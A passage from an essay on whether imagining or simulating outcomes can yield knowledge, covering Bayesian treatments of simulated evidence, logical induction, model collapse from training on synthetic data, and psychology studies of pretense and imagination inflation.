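Lombrozo finds a similar pattern in language models. When asked whether 420 is 60 per cent of 700, OpenAI's GPT-4 first answered "no", then multiplied 0.60 by 700, got 420 and changed its answer without receiving any feedback. Research that Lombrozo cites suggests that such intermediate steps help when a model's training data contain many links between closely related facts but few between distant ones. The model can then reach a distant conclusion through several short steps, each fairly accurate. The exchange left the model's parameters unchanged, and the corrected answer existed only in the text. The gain would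 outlast the conversation only if someone saved that text or trained the model on it.

An ideal learner would not need learning by thinking, because it would work out every consequence of a new fact immediately. Real minds and machines have limited time and memory and cannot predict which consequences they will need. A person who buys a wide glass has no reason to calculate in the shop the angle at which it will spill. Lombrozo therefore expects learning by thinking to be most common in systems with limited resources and an uncertain future.

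Lombrozo's account explains how imagining can produce knowledge, but it does not guarantee that it will. If the stored information is wrong, making it accessible only produces a false belief that is easier to put into words. She accepts this but still expects the results to be somewhat reliable, because evolution, experience or a designer has shaped the processes involved.

Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, are less confident about the role of evolution. They point out that natural selection favours abilities that work better than the available alternatives, even if those abilities are quite unreliable. An error-prone ability that uses little energy may beat an accurate one that uses more. Imagination may also have evolved mainly for dealing with other people, in which case there is less reason to trust it about rolling stones.

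### A simulation is evidence about the model

The woman with the imaginary glasses has discovered that, in her model of liquids, the wide glass spills first. She has learned something about real glasses only to the extent that her model is right about how liquids spill.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that she starts out undecided between the two glasses, and that she trusts her model to be right on 90 per cent of questions like this one. Her imagination is also a little erratic, so a single attempt matches her model's overall verdict only 80 per cent of the time. If the wide glass spills first in her first attempt, her probability that it really does so should be

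0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The first product covers the case where the attempt reflects her model and her model is right, and the second covers the case where the attempt misrepresents her model and her model is wrong. If she tries three times with the same result, she can be almost sure what her model predicts, and her probability rises to about 0.89. Further attempts bring it closer to 0.9, but never above it. If she treated each attempt as a separate look at real glasses, her probability would be about 0.96 after the third, which is higher than her model's reliability justifies.

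To go beyond 0.9, she needs a reason to trust her model more. Kinberg and Levy discuss two possible reasons to trust a computer simulation. We may have run it many times and found its results to be right, or we may understand the code and have good grounds for accepting the theory behind it. They argue that the same applies to imagination. If we know the right principles and deliberately follow them, we are doing ordinary hypothetical reasoning, and calling the result "knowledge via the imagination" makes no more sense than crediting a sum to the blackboard. If we do not know the principles, we have to rely on our track record.

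That record is mixed, even for simple physical events. Many people, including some who have studied physics, expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it actually travels in a straight line. In one study, people watched two objects collide and judged which was heavier. They were right up to 95 per cent of the time when both objects had been moving, but sometimes less than 30 per cent of the time when one had been still. Kinberg and Levy admit that these studies do not always establish whether participants used their imagination. Still, they suggest that a person should ask how well she does on a particular type of question, because no single accuracy figure covers all uses of imagination.

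The inventor Nikola Tesla seems to have overstated his record when he claimed that he built and tested devices in his mind and that they always worked as he had imagined. The philosopher Amy Kind uses him as an example of imagination providing knowledge. Kinberg and Levy reply that he also spent years trying and failing to transmit energy without wires. Tesla himself credited his successes to engineering theory and blamed his early failures on not yet knowing enough of the principles.

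Aronowitz and Lombrozo would object to part of this account, because they reject the idea that a person first observes her own model and then infers something about the world. That idea seems to require one part of the mind to watch another, and it requires her to know what makes her model reliable, which most people don't. It also splits what looks like a single process into separate steps. Their criticism is convincing if the account is meant to describe what goes on in people's heads. Someone who imagines the glasses thinks about glasses, and may never think about her model. But the principle concerns how confident she is entitled to be. A driver can read a petrol gauge without thinking about how it works, but she still shouldn't trust the reading if the gauge is faulty.

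Learning about a model can change what we believe about the world. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a case from physics, which they take from the philosopher Eran Tal. The Bose-Hubbard model makes predictions about particles called bosons in a lattice. The results of a 2001 experiment in Munich seemed to agree with the model, and those of a 2004 experiment in Zurich seemed not to. A third group then ran a computer simulation of experiments of this kind and found that the model predicted results like those from Zurich. The physicists learned, without taking new measurements, that measurements they already had supported the theory.

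### Probabilities that change through thought alone

The standard Bayesian theory has trouble with cases like this because it assumes that a thinker already gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and so has worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to new observations. It doesn't cover the physicist who discovers what her theory predicts, or the woman who derives the formula for the glasses, because the standard theory assumes they had already worked these things out.

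The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking or calculation, without any new observation. One of his main examples was chess. The rules settle whether White can force a win from a given position, so a perfect reasoner would always give a forced win a probability of 0 or 1. A human player might reasonably start at 0.6, look a few moves ahead, and go up to 0.8 because she has learned more about what the rules imply.

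Good's idea also applies to ordinary arithmetic. Before calculating the thousandth digit of π, a thinker can sensibly give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7. Once the calculation is done, that probability should become 0 or 1. The idea allows this change but does not specify exactly how probabilities should move while a calculation is unfinished.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, sets a standard for doing this well. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as its price in a betting market. A ticket that pays £1 if the thousandth digit of π is 7 might cost 10p. The traders are simple computer programs with different strategies. One might buy whenever a certain pattern appears, and another might look for prices that have been too high in the past.

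The standard is that no trader whose strategy runs reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose the market charged 30p for every ticket of this kind on digits too hard to calculate in time. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could keep selling these tickets and grow steadily richer. To prevent this, the market has to lower its price to about 10p. Once someone calculates a particular digit, the price of its ticket goes to £1 if the digit is a 7 and to nothing if it isn't.

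Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined demands balance, and these become its new probabilities. Conditionalization would instead require the program to start with a probability for each possible result of its own computation, then look up its new probabilities when one of those results occurs. The program is far too slow for practical use, but a person can still take from it the more modest lesson that her guesses about unfinished calculations should not be wrong in ways she could easily have noticed.

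Both accounts deal with what follows from assumptions a thinker already has. They can explain how a woman becomes certain that, if water behaves as her formula assumes, the wide glass spills first, but she cannot learn from them whether water does behave that way. Water can cling to the rim and bulge slightly above it before it runs over, so the true angle may be a little larger than the formula gives, and she will not discover this by working through the formula again.

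## What goes wrong when imagined outcomes are counted as evidence?

If the robot at the bridge adds its 96 simulated crossings to its evidence record, it becomes about five times more certain of how often the bridge is clear, but its estimate gets worse on average.

### Ninety-six crossings that never happened

Before its first trip, the robot treated every chance of a quick crossing, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. One quick trip and one blocked trip turn this into a dome-shaped curve that statisticians call Beta(2,2). Each 2 is the number of crossings of that kind plus one. For any Beta(a, b),

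mean = a / (a + b) and variance = ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)).

The robot's mean is therefore 0.5 and its variance is 4/80, or 0.05. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.224. The robot's best guess is that the bridge is clear half the time, but three times in ten or seven times in ten would also be plausible.

In the original story, the robot used a chance of one half for every simulated crossing. Suppose instead that it records each simulated crossing as real and uses its revised belief to simulate the next. If S of the 96 crossings are quick, its final belief is Beta(2 + S, 98 − S), with mean (2 + S)/100.

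In one run, 74 crossings might be quick. The robot's mean then rises to 0.76 and its standard deviation falls to 0.042, which puts its earlier estimate of one half six standard deviations away. Another run might produce 30 quick crossings and a mean of 0.32, with about the same confidence. Roughly four runs in ten end with a mean below 0.3 or above 0.7.

Across all possible runs, the average number of quick crossings is 48, so the expected new mean is still 0.5. The *law of total variance* describes what happens to the uncertainty. If θ is the chance of a quick crossing, then

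Var(θ) = variance of the new means + average variance that remains within a run.

The left side is 0.05. In this process S has a variance of 96 × 4 × 100 / 80 = 480, and dividing by 100² gives 0.048 for the new means. That leaves 0.002 within a run:

0.05 = 0.048 + 0.002.

The means of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.219, while the robot's standard deviation within a single run is typically about 0.045.

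The same calculation applies to 96 real crossings, but there the change in the mean reflects how the bridge behaves, so the robot is right to become more confident. Simulated crossings change the mean just as much, but that change comes from random numbers.

Counting the simulated outcomes as evidence makes the estimate less accurate. If Beta(2,2) was a fair summary of the two real trips, leaving the estimate at one half gives an expected squared error of 0.05. The simulation adds variance of 0.048 that is unrelated to the bridge, which raises the expected squared error to 0.098. The robot's typical error is the square root of that, about 0.31, which is seven times the 0.045 it reports.

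A robot that keeps the chance at one half throughout avoids most of the scatter, because its mean usually moves by only about 0.05, but it still ends up almost as overconfident.

### An urn that fills itself

The mathematician George Pólya described a process that works the same way. An urn starts with two green balls and two red balls. Someone draws one at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After 96 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and the share of green ones has the same distribution as the robot's new mean.

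The first ball is green with probability 1/2. If it is green, the next is green with probability 3/5, and after three greens in a row the probability is 5/7. An early run of one colour therefore makes more of that colour likely. Later draws matter less, because one extra ball barely changes the share of each colour when the urn already holds 90. The shares eventually settle at values determined only by chance.

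The urn is not biased towards either colour. After the first draw, the share of green is either 3/5 or 2/5, which averages to 1/2. At every later step, the expected next share also equals the current one. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

### Why the average gives no warning

Bayesian learning from real evidence has this property too. Before a thinker finds out whether E is true, her probability for H is

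Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H | E) + Pr(not E) × Pr(H | not E).

The right side is her expected probability for H after she finds out. This result is sometimes called *conservation of expected evidence*. The woman with the barometer gives a low reading a probability of 0.3, and she will be certain of a storm if the reading is low and certain of clear sky otherwise. Her expected probability of a storm after checking is therefore 0.3, the same as her current probability. She can expect the barometer to change her mind even though the expected change in her probability is zero. If an investigation will probably raise her confidence a little, there must be a smaller chance that it will lower it a lot.

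*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) describes a related condition called the *reflection principle*, under which a person's probability for a claim is the average of the probabilities she might later give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Most philosophers agree that this need not hold for every change of belief. For example, someone who expects to forget what she had for lunch should not become less sure of it now.

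Huttegger proves that a generalised version of the principle holds exactly when we can represent the change in opinion as conditionalization on some piece of information, even if the person could not put that information into words. He therefore considers the principle necessary for rational learning, but not sufficient. In one of his examples, a person will end up in one of two states of opinion, and in each she will be 90 per cent sure that she is in the other. Both states are clearly defective, yet her possible later probabilities can still average out to her present ones.

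The robot's possible new beliefs about the bridge also average out to its old one, so this test does not detect its mistake. A stricter, conditional version of the principle does. Under it, a person who supposes that she will end up giving something a probability of 0.76 should already give it 0.76 on that supposition. Before the simulation starts, the right probability for a quick crossing is one half, even supposing that the run will end at 0.76, because the result depends on random numbers and is not evidence about the bridge. If the run consisted of 96 real crossings, the right probability on the same supposition would be 0.76.

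### What the same simulations are good for

The means of different runs scatter by 0.219, almost as much as the 0.224 the robot started with. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) uses this scatter to measure uncertainty.

In one approach, we are uncertain about a quantity because some of the data are missing. If the robot could watch every crossing that will ever take place, it would only have to count. The approach is to simulate the missing observations and calculate the quantity from the completed data, then start again from the real observations and simulate a different future. Each future gives one value, and the spread of these values represents the uncertainty.

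The method relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It implies that if the simulated observations come from an ordinary Bayesian model, the estimates from infinitely long simulated futures have exactly the distribution that the model already gave to the unknown quantity. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a bell curve whose centre is unknown. The usual formula gives the centre a distribution with a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.30. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations, and the final estimates had almost the same distribution.

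The robot could do the same by simulating a thousand long futures from its two real crossings, noting where each one ended, and deleting the simulated crossings. The end points would vary widely, correctly showing that two crossings leave a lot of uncertainty. The robot's mistake was to simulate one future and count its end point as new evidence.

The robot doesn't need this method, because it can calculate its uncertainty directly from Beta(2,2). The method is more useful when no such formula is available. The user only has to specify a rule for predicting the next observation, and the rule must meet conditions that ensure the estimates converge as the simulated data grow. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses this approach to sort data into groups. The answer is still only as good as the prediction rule, and Fong and colleagues describe the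 effect of a wrong model as an open question.

### Models that train on their own output

*Generative models* learn from examples to produce new text, images or other data of the same kind. People publish much of this output online, where developers collect training data for later models. So simulated outcomes can enter the evidence record on a very large scale.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argued that training models on data generated by earlier models leads to *model collapse*. A model first loses information about rare cases. Later it produces data that have little resemblance to the original and are often much less varied.

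The simplest version of their argument also applies to the robot. Suppose that after each batch of 96 simulated crossings it deletes everything else, including its real crossings, and uses the share of quick crossings in that batch to simulate the next. Eventually a batch will be all quick or all slow, and every batch after that will be the same. A word can disappear in the same way if a batch of generated text happens not to contain it and the next model is trained only on that batch. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the time until this happens grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

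Shumailov and colleagues also considered models that each fit a bell curve to the previous model's output. The width of the curve eventually shrinks to zero, while its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, as the robot's mean did. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the shrinking width does not cause this growth.

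Shumailov and colleagues then tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and found that training on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. The later models performed worse than the first but still learned some of the task. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

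### Does keeping the real data solve the problem?

Developers usually keep their old data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two training methods. One replaces the data in each round, and the other accumulates it, so that every model trains on the original data and all the synthetic data so far.

They analysed the difference in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model has an expected squared error of c, then after n rounds the errors are

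- replacing: c × n
- accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

After ten rounds, replacing the data gives a squared error of 10c, and accumulating it gives 1.55c. When data accumulates, the newest batch in round i is 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds c/i² to the squared error instead of c.

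Their experiments mostly agreed. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data was "real" only in that it came from outside the loop. The models got worse when each round's output replaced the previous data, but did as well as before or better when the data accumulated. Having more data did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement dataset grew to the same size. With models that generate pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

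Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, even if it never falls. The robot with the urn meets this standard because it kept its two real crossings. However long it simulates, its expected squared error will stay below 0.1, twice the original figure. Keeping the real data therefore limits the expected error but does not bring the estimate any closer to the truth.

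A model needs new real data to get closer to the truth. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, work out how much is enough when a model fits a bell curve and developers cannot tell real data from synthetic. The expected squared error of the estimated centre never exceeds twice its initial value, whatever the mixture. Each round's new real data make up some fraction of all the data so far. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if the sum of these fractions grows without limit as rounds are added.

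If all batches are the same size and 1 per cent of each is real, the real data added in round t makes up roughly 0.01/t of all the data so far. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so the estimates eventually reach the truth. If the real part of each batch also shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the fractions fall like 1/t². Their sum is then finite, and some error remains for ever.

Convergence can take a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer show that it is as fast as with real data alone if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but that it gets slower as the synthetic share rises above half. In a rough calculation for their setup, halving the squared error with purely real data requires doubling the number of rounds. If 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, it requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32, and at 99 per cent by about a million billion.

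### Why researchers still disagree

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications. One counts any loss of performance compared with training on real data, while another requires performance to keep getting worse without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

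Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data after each round. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. The experiments seem to support this, since glasses disappeared from the faces even when earlier data was kept.

Other disagreements come from differences in the synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, whereas Turgeman and Tirer allow almost all the new data to be synthetic. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) explains that the proof concerns a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a "bad" source that differs from the real one. Because that source stays wrong, adding more data from it does not correct the error. In Turgeman and Tirer's setup, the synthetic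 data come from the latest model, so the data improve when the model does.

The type of model matters too. *When Models Don't Collapse* shows that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a common kind of image generator that receives fresh real data in every round. It identifies four sources of error and finds that one alone is enough to push the model steadily away from the real data. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curve doesn't have this problem because it has the right shape from the start, and only its centre and width have to be estimated. Their guarantee may therefore not hold for a large neural network.

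### How an outside check adds information

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs, of which 300 are valid. If developers train the model on all of them, they don't teach it to write valid proofs more often. If they instead keep only the proofs that pass the checker, every training example is valid.

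An imperfect checker can also help. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and the checker passes 95 per cent of the valid ones and 5 per cent of the invalid ones. The training set then contains 285 valid proofs and 35 invalid ones, so 89 per cent of it is valid. The share rises only because the checker passes valid proofs more often than invalid ones; if it passed both equally often, the share would stay at 30 per cent.

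That difference is information the model's own samples did not contain. The model chose which proofs to attempt by random sampling, and the checker then applied the rules of logic to determine which ones passed. Like calculating a digit of π, checking a proof works out something that already followed from the axioms, without observing the world. The model could not reliably determine the result on its own.

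*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting synthetic data this way can prevent collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection worked much better than unverified synthetic data, and in some settings better than a full human-written dataset.

The robot's simulated crossings seem harder to check than a proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. No fact about the bridge makes a particular simulated crossing right or wrong. Quick crossings may be more or less common in the simulation than on the real bridge, but a checker could correct that only with information about the bridge.

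Selection can also distort how often different outcomes appear in the training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that a perfect verifier could keep repeated training stable, but finds that selection by narrow criteria speeds up the loss of variety. For example, a hospital that compares synthetic patient records with its own small collection will tend to keep the ones that resemble patients it has already seen. Even with a perfect proof checker, if a model succeeds mostly with short, familiar proofs, those will dominate the selection, and less common methods may disappear from its output.

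Another approach is to let the model invent the questions and get the answers from elsewhere. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model's developers generate a large set of synthetic questions, select those that target its current weaknesses, and have a strong labeller answer them. This resembles Hallucinated Replay, which paired an imaginary starting point with a real outcome. The new information comes from the labeller, so the method will not correct mistakes that the labeller and the model share.

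## Do people keep what they imagine apart from what they believe?

When a two-year-old holds a banana to her ear and says hello, she does not seem to become confused about bananas or telephones. Most children start to pretend between about 18 and 24 months, while they are still learning what things are. The psychologist Alan Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, thought this needed explaining, because one would expect a child's mind at that stage to store only what is true.

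### Two theories of quarantine

Leslie considers a child who pretends that a shell is a cup. Suppose she has a mental symbol, CUP, which is linked to the look of cups, and she pretends by linking it to the look of shells as well. If her mind treats both links the same way, CUP now means "cup or shell", and more pretending makes her symbols even less specific. Eventually she can't pretend that a shell is a cup, because she already classes shells as cups. Leslie calls this problem *representational abuse*. It resembles the robot's mistake of recording simulated crossings as real ones.

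Leslie's solution is *decoupling*. The child copies an ordinary thought, such as "this cup contains tea", and her mind in effect puts the copy in quotation marks. Someone who reads that Ann said "this cup contains tea" does not conclude that it does, and the child's quoted thought likewise stays separate from what she believes. She can therefore know that the cup is empty while pretending that it contains tea. Leslie points out that statements about what people think work in a similar way. "Ann thinks there is a spoon on the table" can be true when there is no spoon, just as a child can pretend to use a spoon that isn't there. He concludes that pretending is an early form of understanding minds.

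In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich propose that the mind keeps pretend thoughts separate from beliefs, in a store they call the Possible World Box. These thoughts can have the same content and form as beliefs, and the same mental processes draw conclusions from them, but the mind uses those conclusions differently. To pretend that a cup contains tea, a child fills the box with what she already believes, changes whatever conflicts with the cup containing tea, and works out what follows.

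That explanation is incomplete, because people also add things that do not follow from anything. Nichols and Stich asked pairs of college students to act out a visit to a fancy restaurant. In one pair, the customer asked for a sharper knife for his lamb chops. The waiter came back with an imaginary Japanese sword, crushed peppercorns under his heel, and accidentally beheaded the customer's companion. Nichols and Stich attribute such additions to a "Script Elaborator". They also hold that the waiter had a real desire to behave in a way that fitted the story in the box, rather than any pretend desires.

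Leslie thinks a child needs some idea of pretending in order to pretend, while Nichols and Stich think she only has to act as would be appropriate if the story were true. Nichols and Stich's theory also suggests that supposing something should lead to much the same conclusions as believing it. That doesn't fit easily with Zhao and colleagues' finding that students judged less accurately when they supposed a fact than when they learned it, though perhaps people are careless about what they include in the situation they imagine.

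### How imagination gets out

The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who defended Galileo's thought experiment against Norton, has collected cases in which people do not keep imagination apart from belief. In what she calls *imaginative contagion*, merely imagining something has effects that we would expect only from perceiving or believing it.

In a related experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, participants watched sugar go into two bottles, then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide." They knew both bottles held sugar and had chosen which got which label, but they were still less willing to drink from the one marked as poison.

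Gendler says that someone in this position believes the sugar is harmless but has an *alief* that it is dangerous. An alief is an automatic combination of a thought, a feeling and a readiness to act, and it does not respond to evidence as a belief should. On this account, the label can change what people do without changing what they believe. Some critics accept that people are reluctant to drink but doubt that the thought, the feeling and the readiness to act make up a single mental state, since each can occur without the others.

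### Memories without labels

Imagination affects beliefs about the past more easily. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term *reality monitoring* for the process of deciding whether a remembered event happened or was imagined. On their account, memories aren't reliably marked as real or imagined, so people have to judge from what the memory is like. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer sense of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the mental effort of imagining them. This usually works, but people can mistake a vivid fantasy that took little effort to imagine for something that happened.

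Johnson, Raye and two colleagues had already tested this in 1979. They showed people pictures of common objects, some more often than others, and asked them to imagine the same pictures varying numbers of times. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and the effect was stronger in people with vivid imagery. This is about the closest human parallel to the robot that adds imagined crossings to its count of real ones.

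Imagining can also affect beliefs about childhood. Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman (1996), in *Imagination Inflation*, asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, the participants imagined some of these events and then rated all of them again. Of those who imagined tripping and breaking a window with their hand, 24 per cent became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not imagine it. People who became more confident did not necessarily have a false memory, and many may still have thought the accident unlikely.

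The psychologists Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued in 2001 that the effect was a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time, whatever they do in between. Garry and her colleagues replied that this should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

Another possible explanation is that imagining a broken window reminded some people of a real one. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger ruled this out in 1998 by using simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, in the laboratory, where they knew which actions each participant had performed. The more often participants later imagined an action, the more likely they were to say they had performed it.

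### Learning to like someone by imagining them

These experiments test whether people mistake imagined events for real ones. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked whether imagining an event can change how much people like someone even if they don't mistake the event for a real one.

The researchers recruited 50 people, one of whom fell asleep in the scanner. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated the last 30, who were more likely to be acquaintances. The researchers picked six whom the participant felt neutral about and assigned two each to a high-reward group, a low-reward group, and a baseline group that did not appear in the main task.

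In the scanner, participants saw the names of one high-reward and one low-reward acquaintance and chose the one they expected to have the more pleasant imagined encounter with. They then read a sentence describing a scene and spent eight seconds imagining it. For high-reward acquaintances, the scene was pleasant 80 per cent of the time, for example "Sally wishes you well on your birthday". For low-reward ones, it was pleasant 30 per cent of the time and otherwise neutral or unpleasant, such as when the acquaintance returns a bike broken. Participants then rated how pleasant the encounter had felt. There were 96 trials.

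Participants came to prefer the high-reward acquaintances. The test statistic that Dabas and colleagues report is the highest possible with 49 people, so every participant must have chosen these acquaintances more than half the time. However, this is weak evidence about imagination, because choosing them was the task. A participant could have done the same by noticing which names came with nicer sentences, without imagining anything.

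The ratings of liking are a better test. After allowing for changes in the baseline group, participants liked the high-reward acquaintances more than before (an effect size of r = 0.49), while their liking for the low-reward ones hardly changed. The difference between the high-reward and low-reward acquaintances was smaller but statistically reliable (r = 0.37). Participants who chose the high-reward acquaintances more often tended to show a larger gain in liking, with a correlation of 0.40.

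Dabas and colleagues explain the choices with a standard model of learning from *prediction errors*, the differences between what someone expected and what they got. Each acquaintance has a value, which changes after every imagined encounter:

new value = old value + α × (pleasantness − old value).

A pleasant encounter counts as 1 and an unpleasant one as 0. Every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate α varies from person to person. If α is 0.2, a pleasant encounter with Sally raises her value to 0.6, and another raises it to 0.68. The broken bike then lowers it to about 0.54. The second pleasant encounter adds less than the first because it is less surprising.

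This model fitted best for 32 of the 49 participants. A model that simply repeated earlier choices did better for another 11, and a combination of the two fitted best for the remaining 6. The brain scans were also consistent with the model. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to prediction errors about real rewards, closely followed the model's prediction errors (d = 0.81). When these errors were larger, the region's activity was also more closely coupled with activity in a frontal brain area involved in thinking about other people.

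These prediction errors came only partly from within the participant, though Dabas and colleagues call them "endogenous". The pleasantness was in the participant's mind, but a computer chose each scene at random, so some of the surprise came from not knowing which scene would appear on the screen. To check whether participants were reacting to the sentences or to what they imagined, the researchers compared two models of the striatal activity. A response lasting the full eight seconds fitted the activity better than a brief one, but the sentence was also on screen for all eight seconds. A group that read the sentences without imagining anything would have been a clearer test.

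The extra liking could also come partly from familiarity, because participants chose the high-reward acquaintances more often and so spent more time imagining them. Dabas and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that repeatedly imagining something makes people like it more, whether or not the scene is pleasant. They suggest this may be why liking for the low-reward acquaintances did not fall, but the same effect would raise liking for the high-reward ones more.

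In *Your brain on imagination* (2025), a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, senior researcher Roland Benoit says that "you can paint the world black just by imagining it". This experiment did not show that, since nobody's standing fell reliably, but it may be true of some people. People with anxiety or depression learn faster from negative outcomes, and Dabas and colleagues suggest that imagined setbacks could help sustain these conditions because no real outcome corrects them.

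### Imagining a better route

Yang and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, found no benefit from imagining in a task about facts. Their participants tried to guide a figure across a desert of 24 tiles without hitting quicksand. Safe tiles were always sand, and unsafe ones were quicksand 80 per cent of the time. Participants planned a whole route, then watched the figure walk it and saw whether each tile on the route was sand or quicksand that day. They did this 15 times in each desert.

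Seeing quicksand on a tile once proves that the tile is unsafe. Seeing sand once is weaker evidence. If half the tiles are unsafe, it lowers the chance that the tile is unsafe from 1/2 to 1/6. The hard part is remembering what each tile has turned out to be.

In Yang and Gerstenberg's first study, which had 60 participants, a "counterfactual" group had to go back over the same day after each walk and plan a better route, with the tiles they had uncovered still showing. Another group imagined a new day and planned from a different starting point, and a third group did neither. The groups did about equally well on their real walks. Routes in the counterfactual group crossed an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles, compared with 4.82 in the group that imagined a new day, a difference well within the margin of error.

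The counterfactual group might have learned more without showing it in their walks, so a second study gave its 98 participants an exam at the end of each desert, asking them to mark every tile as safe or unsafe. Planning counterfactual routes improved scores by an estimated 0.24 tiles, with a 95 per cent interval from about one tile worse to one and a half tiles better. A small benefit is still possible, but the study found no sign of a large one.

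Participants took the exercise seriously, since their counterfactual routes crossed fewer unsafe tiles than their real ones. This is not surprising, because they could see the quicksand they had just walked into. Yang and Gerstenberg suggest that the extra planning may have taken more effort than it was worth, or that people who were not asked to imagine alternatives did so anyway. The task may also have been too simple, because avoiding known quicksand takes little imagination.

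### Why one study found learning and the other didn't

Dabas and colleagues measured preferences, while Yang and Gerstenberg measured knowledge of an environment. An imagined birthday greeting can produce a real pleasant feeling, which may be enough to change a preference. But a person can't learn whether a tile is safe from how she feels about it. The researchers had decided where the quicksand was, so participants had no earlier experience to draw on, unlike the people who imagined tilting glasses of water.

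The studies also used different standards for learning. One counted any shift towards the high-reward acquaintances as learning, and there was no right answer about how much to like them. The desert study counted a change of belief only if it made the participant more accurate. Planning counterfactual routes could have made people surer of both their mistakes and their correct guesses without changing their scores.

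Participants also imagined different things in the two studies. In the scanner study, they imagined how an encounter turned out and rated it, so they had an outcome that could surprise them. In the desert study, they drew a line across some tiles and never found out, even in imagination, what was under it. Prediction error requires an outcome, so the model that fitted the first study would not predict learning in the second.

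I don't think the distinction between preferences and facts explains the whole difference. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* cites experiments in which people improved at perceptual tasks through mental imagery, and perceptual skills are not preferences. A study that gave the same people both kinds of task, with the same sort of imagined outcome in each, would help settle this.

### Preferring the path you imagined

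In *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), participants made a series of decisions in which some paths were better than others, so their preferences could be compared with the facts. Imagining a path made people more likely to take it, even when it was the worse choice. The effect depended on how much reward they expected from the path, and it became much weaker when they received feedback.

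The study's model adds a bonus to imagined rewards. Suppose one path is worth 5 points and another 6. If someone imagines the first path and adds a bonus of 2, it seems to be worth 7, and she takes it. She may have imagined correctly where the path led and still overvalued it. Unlike the robot's random drift, which could have gone in either direction, the bonus always favours whatever she imagined.

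However, changing the value of something without experiencing it is not always a mistake. *Beyond Experience* (2025) proposes a model of *fictive learning*, in which an animal that gets a reward in one place also revises the values of options it did not try. The model was built to explain how rodents behave in the two-step task, where a first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, and a reward may follow.

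Say a rat expects a reward half the time at each of two ports, and it knows that when one is good the other tends to be bad. It tries the left port and gets a reward. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the left port's value rises to 0.6. To update the right port, the model also multiplies the error by the correlation between the two ports. If the correlation is −0.8, the right port's value falls by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, to 0.42, although the rat has not been there.

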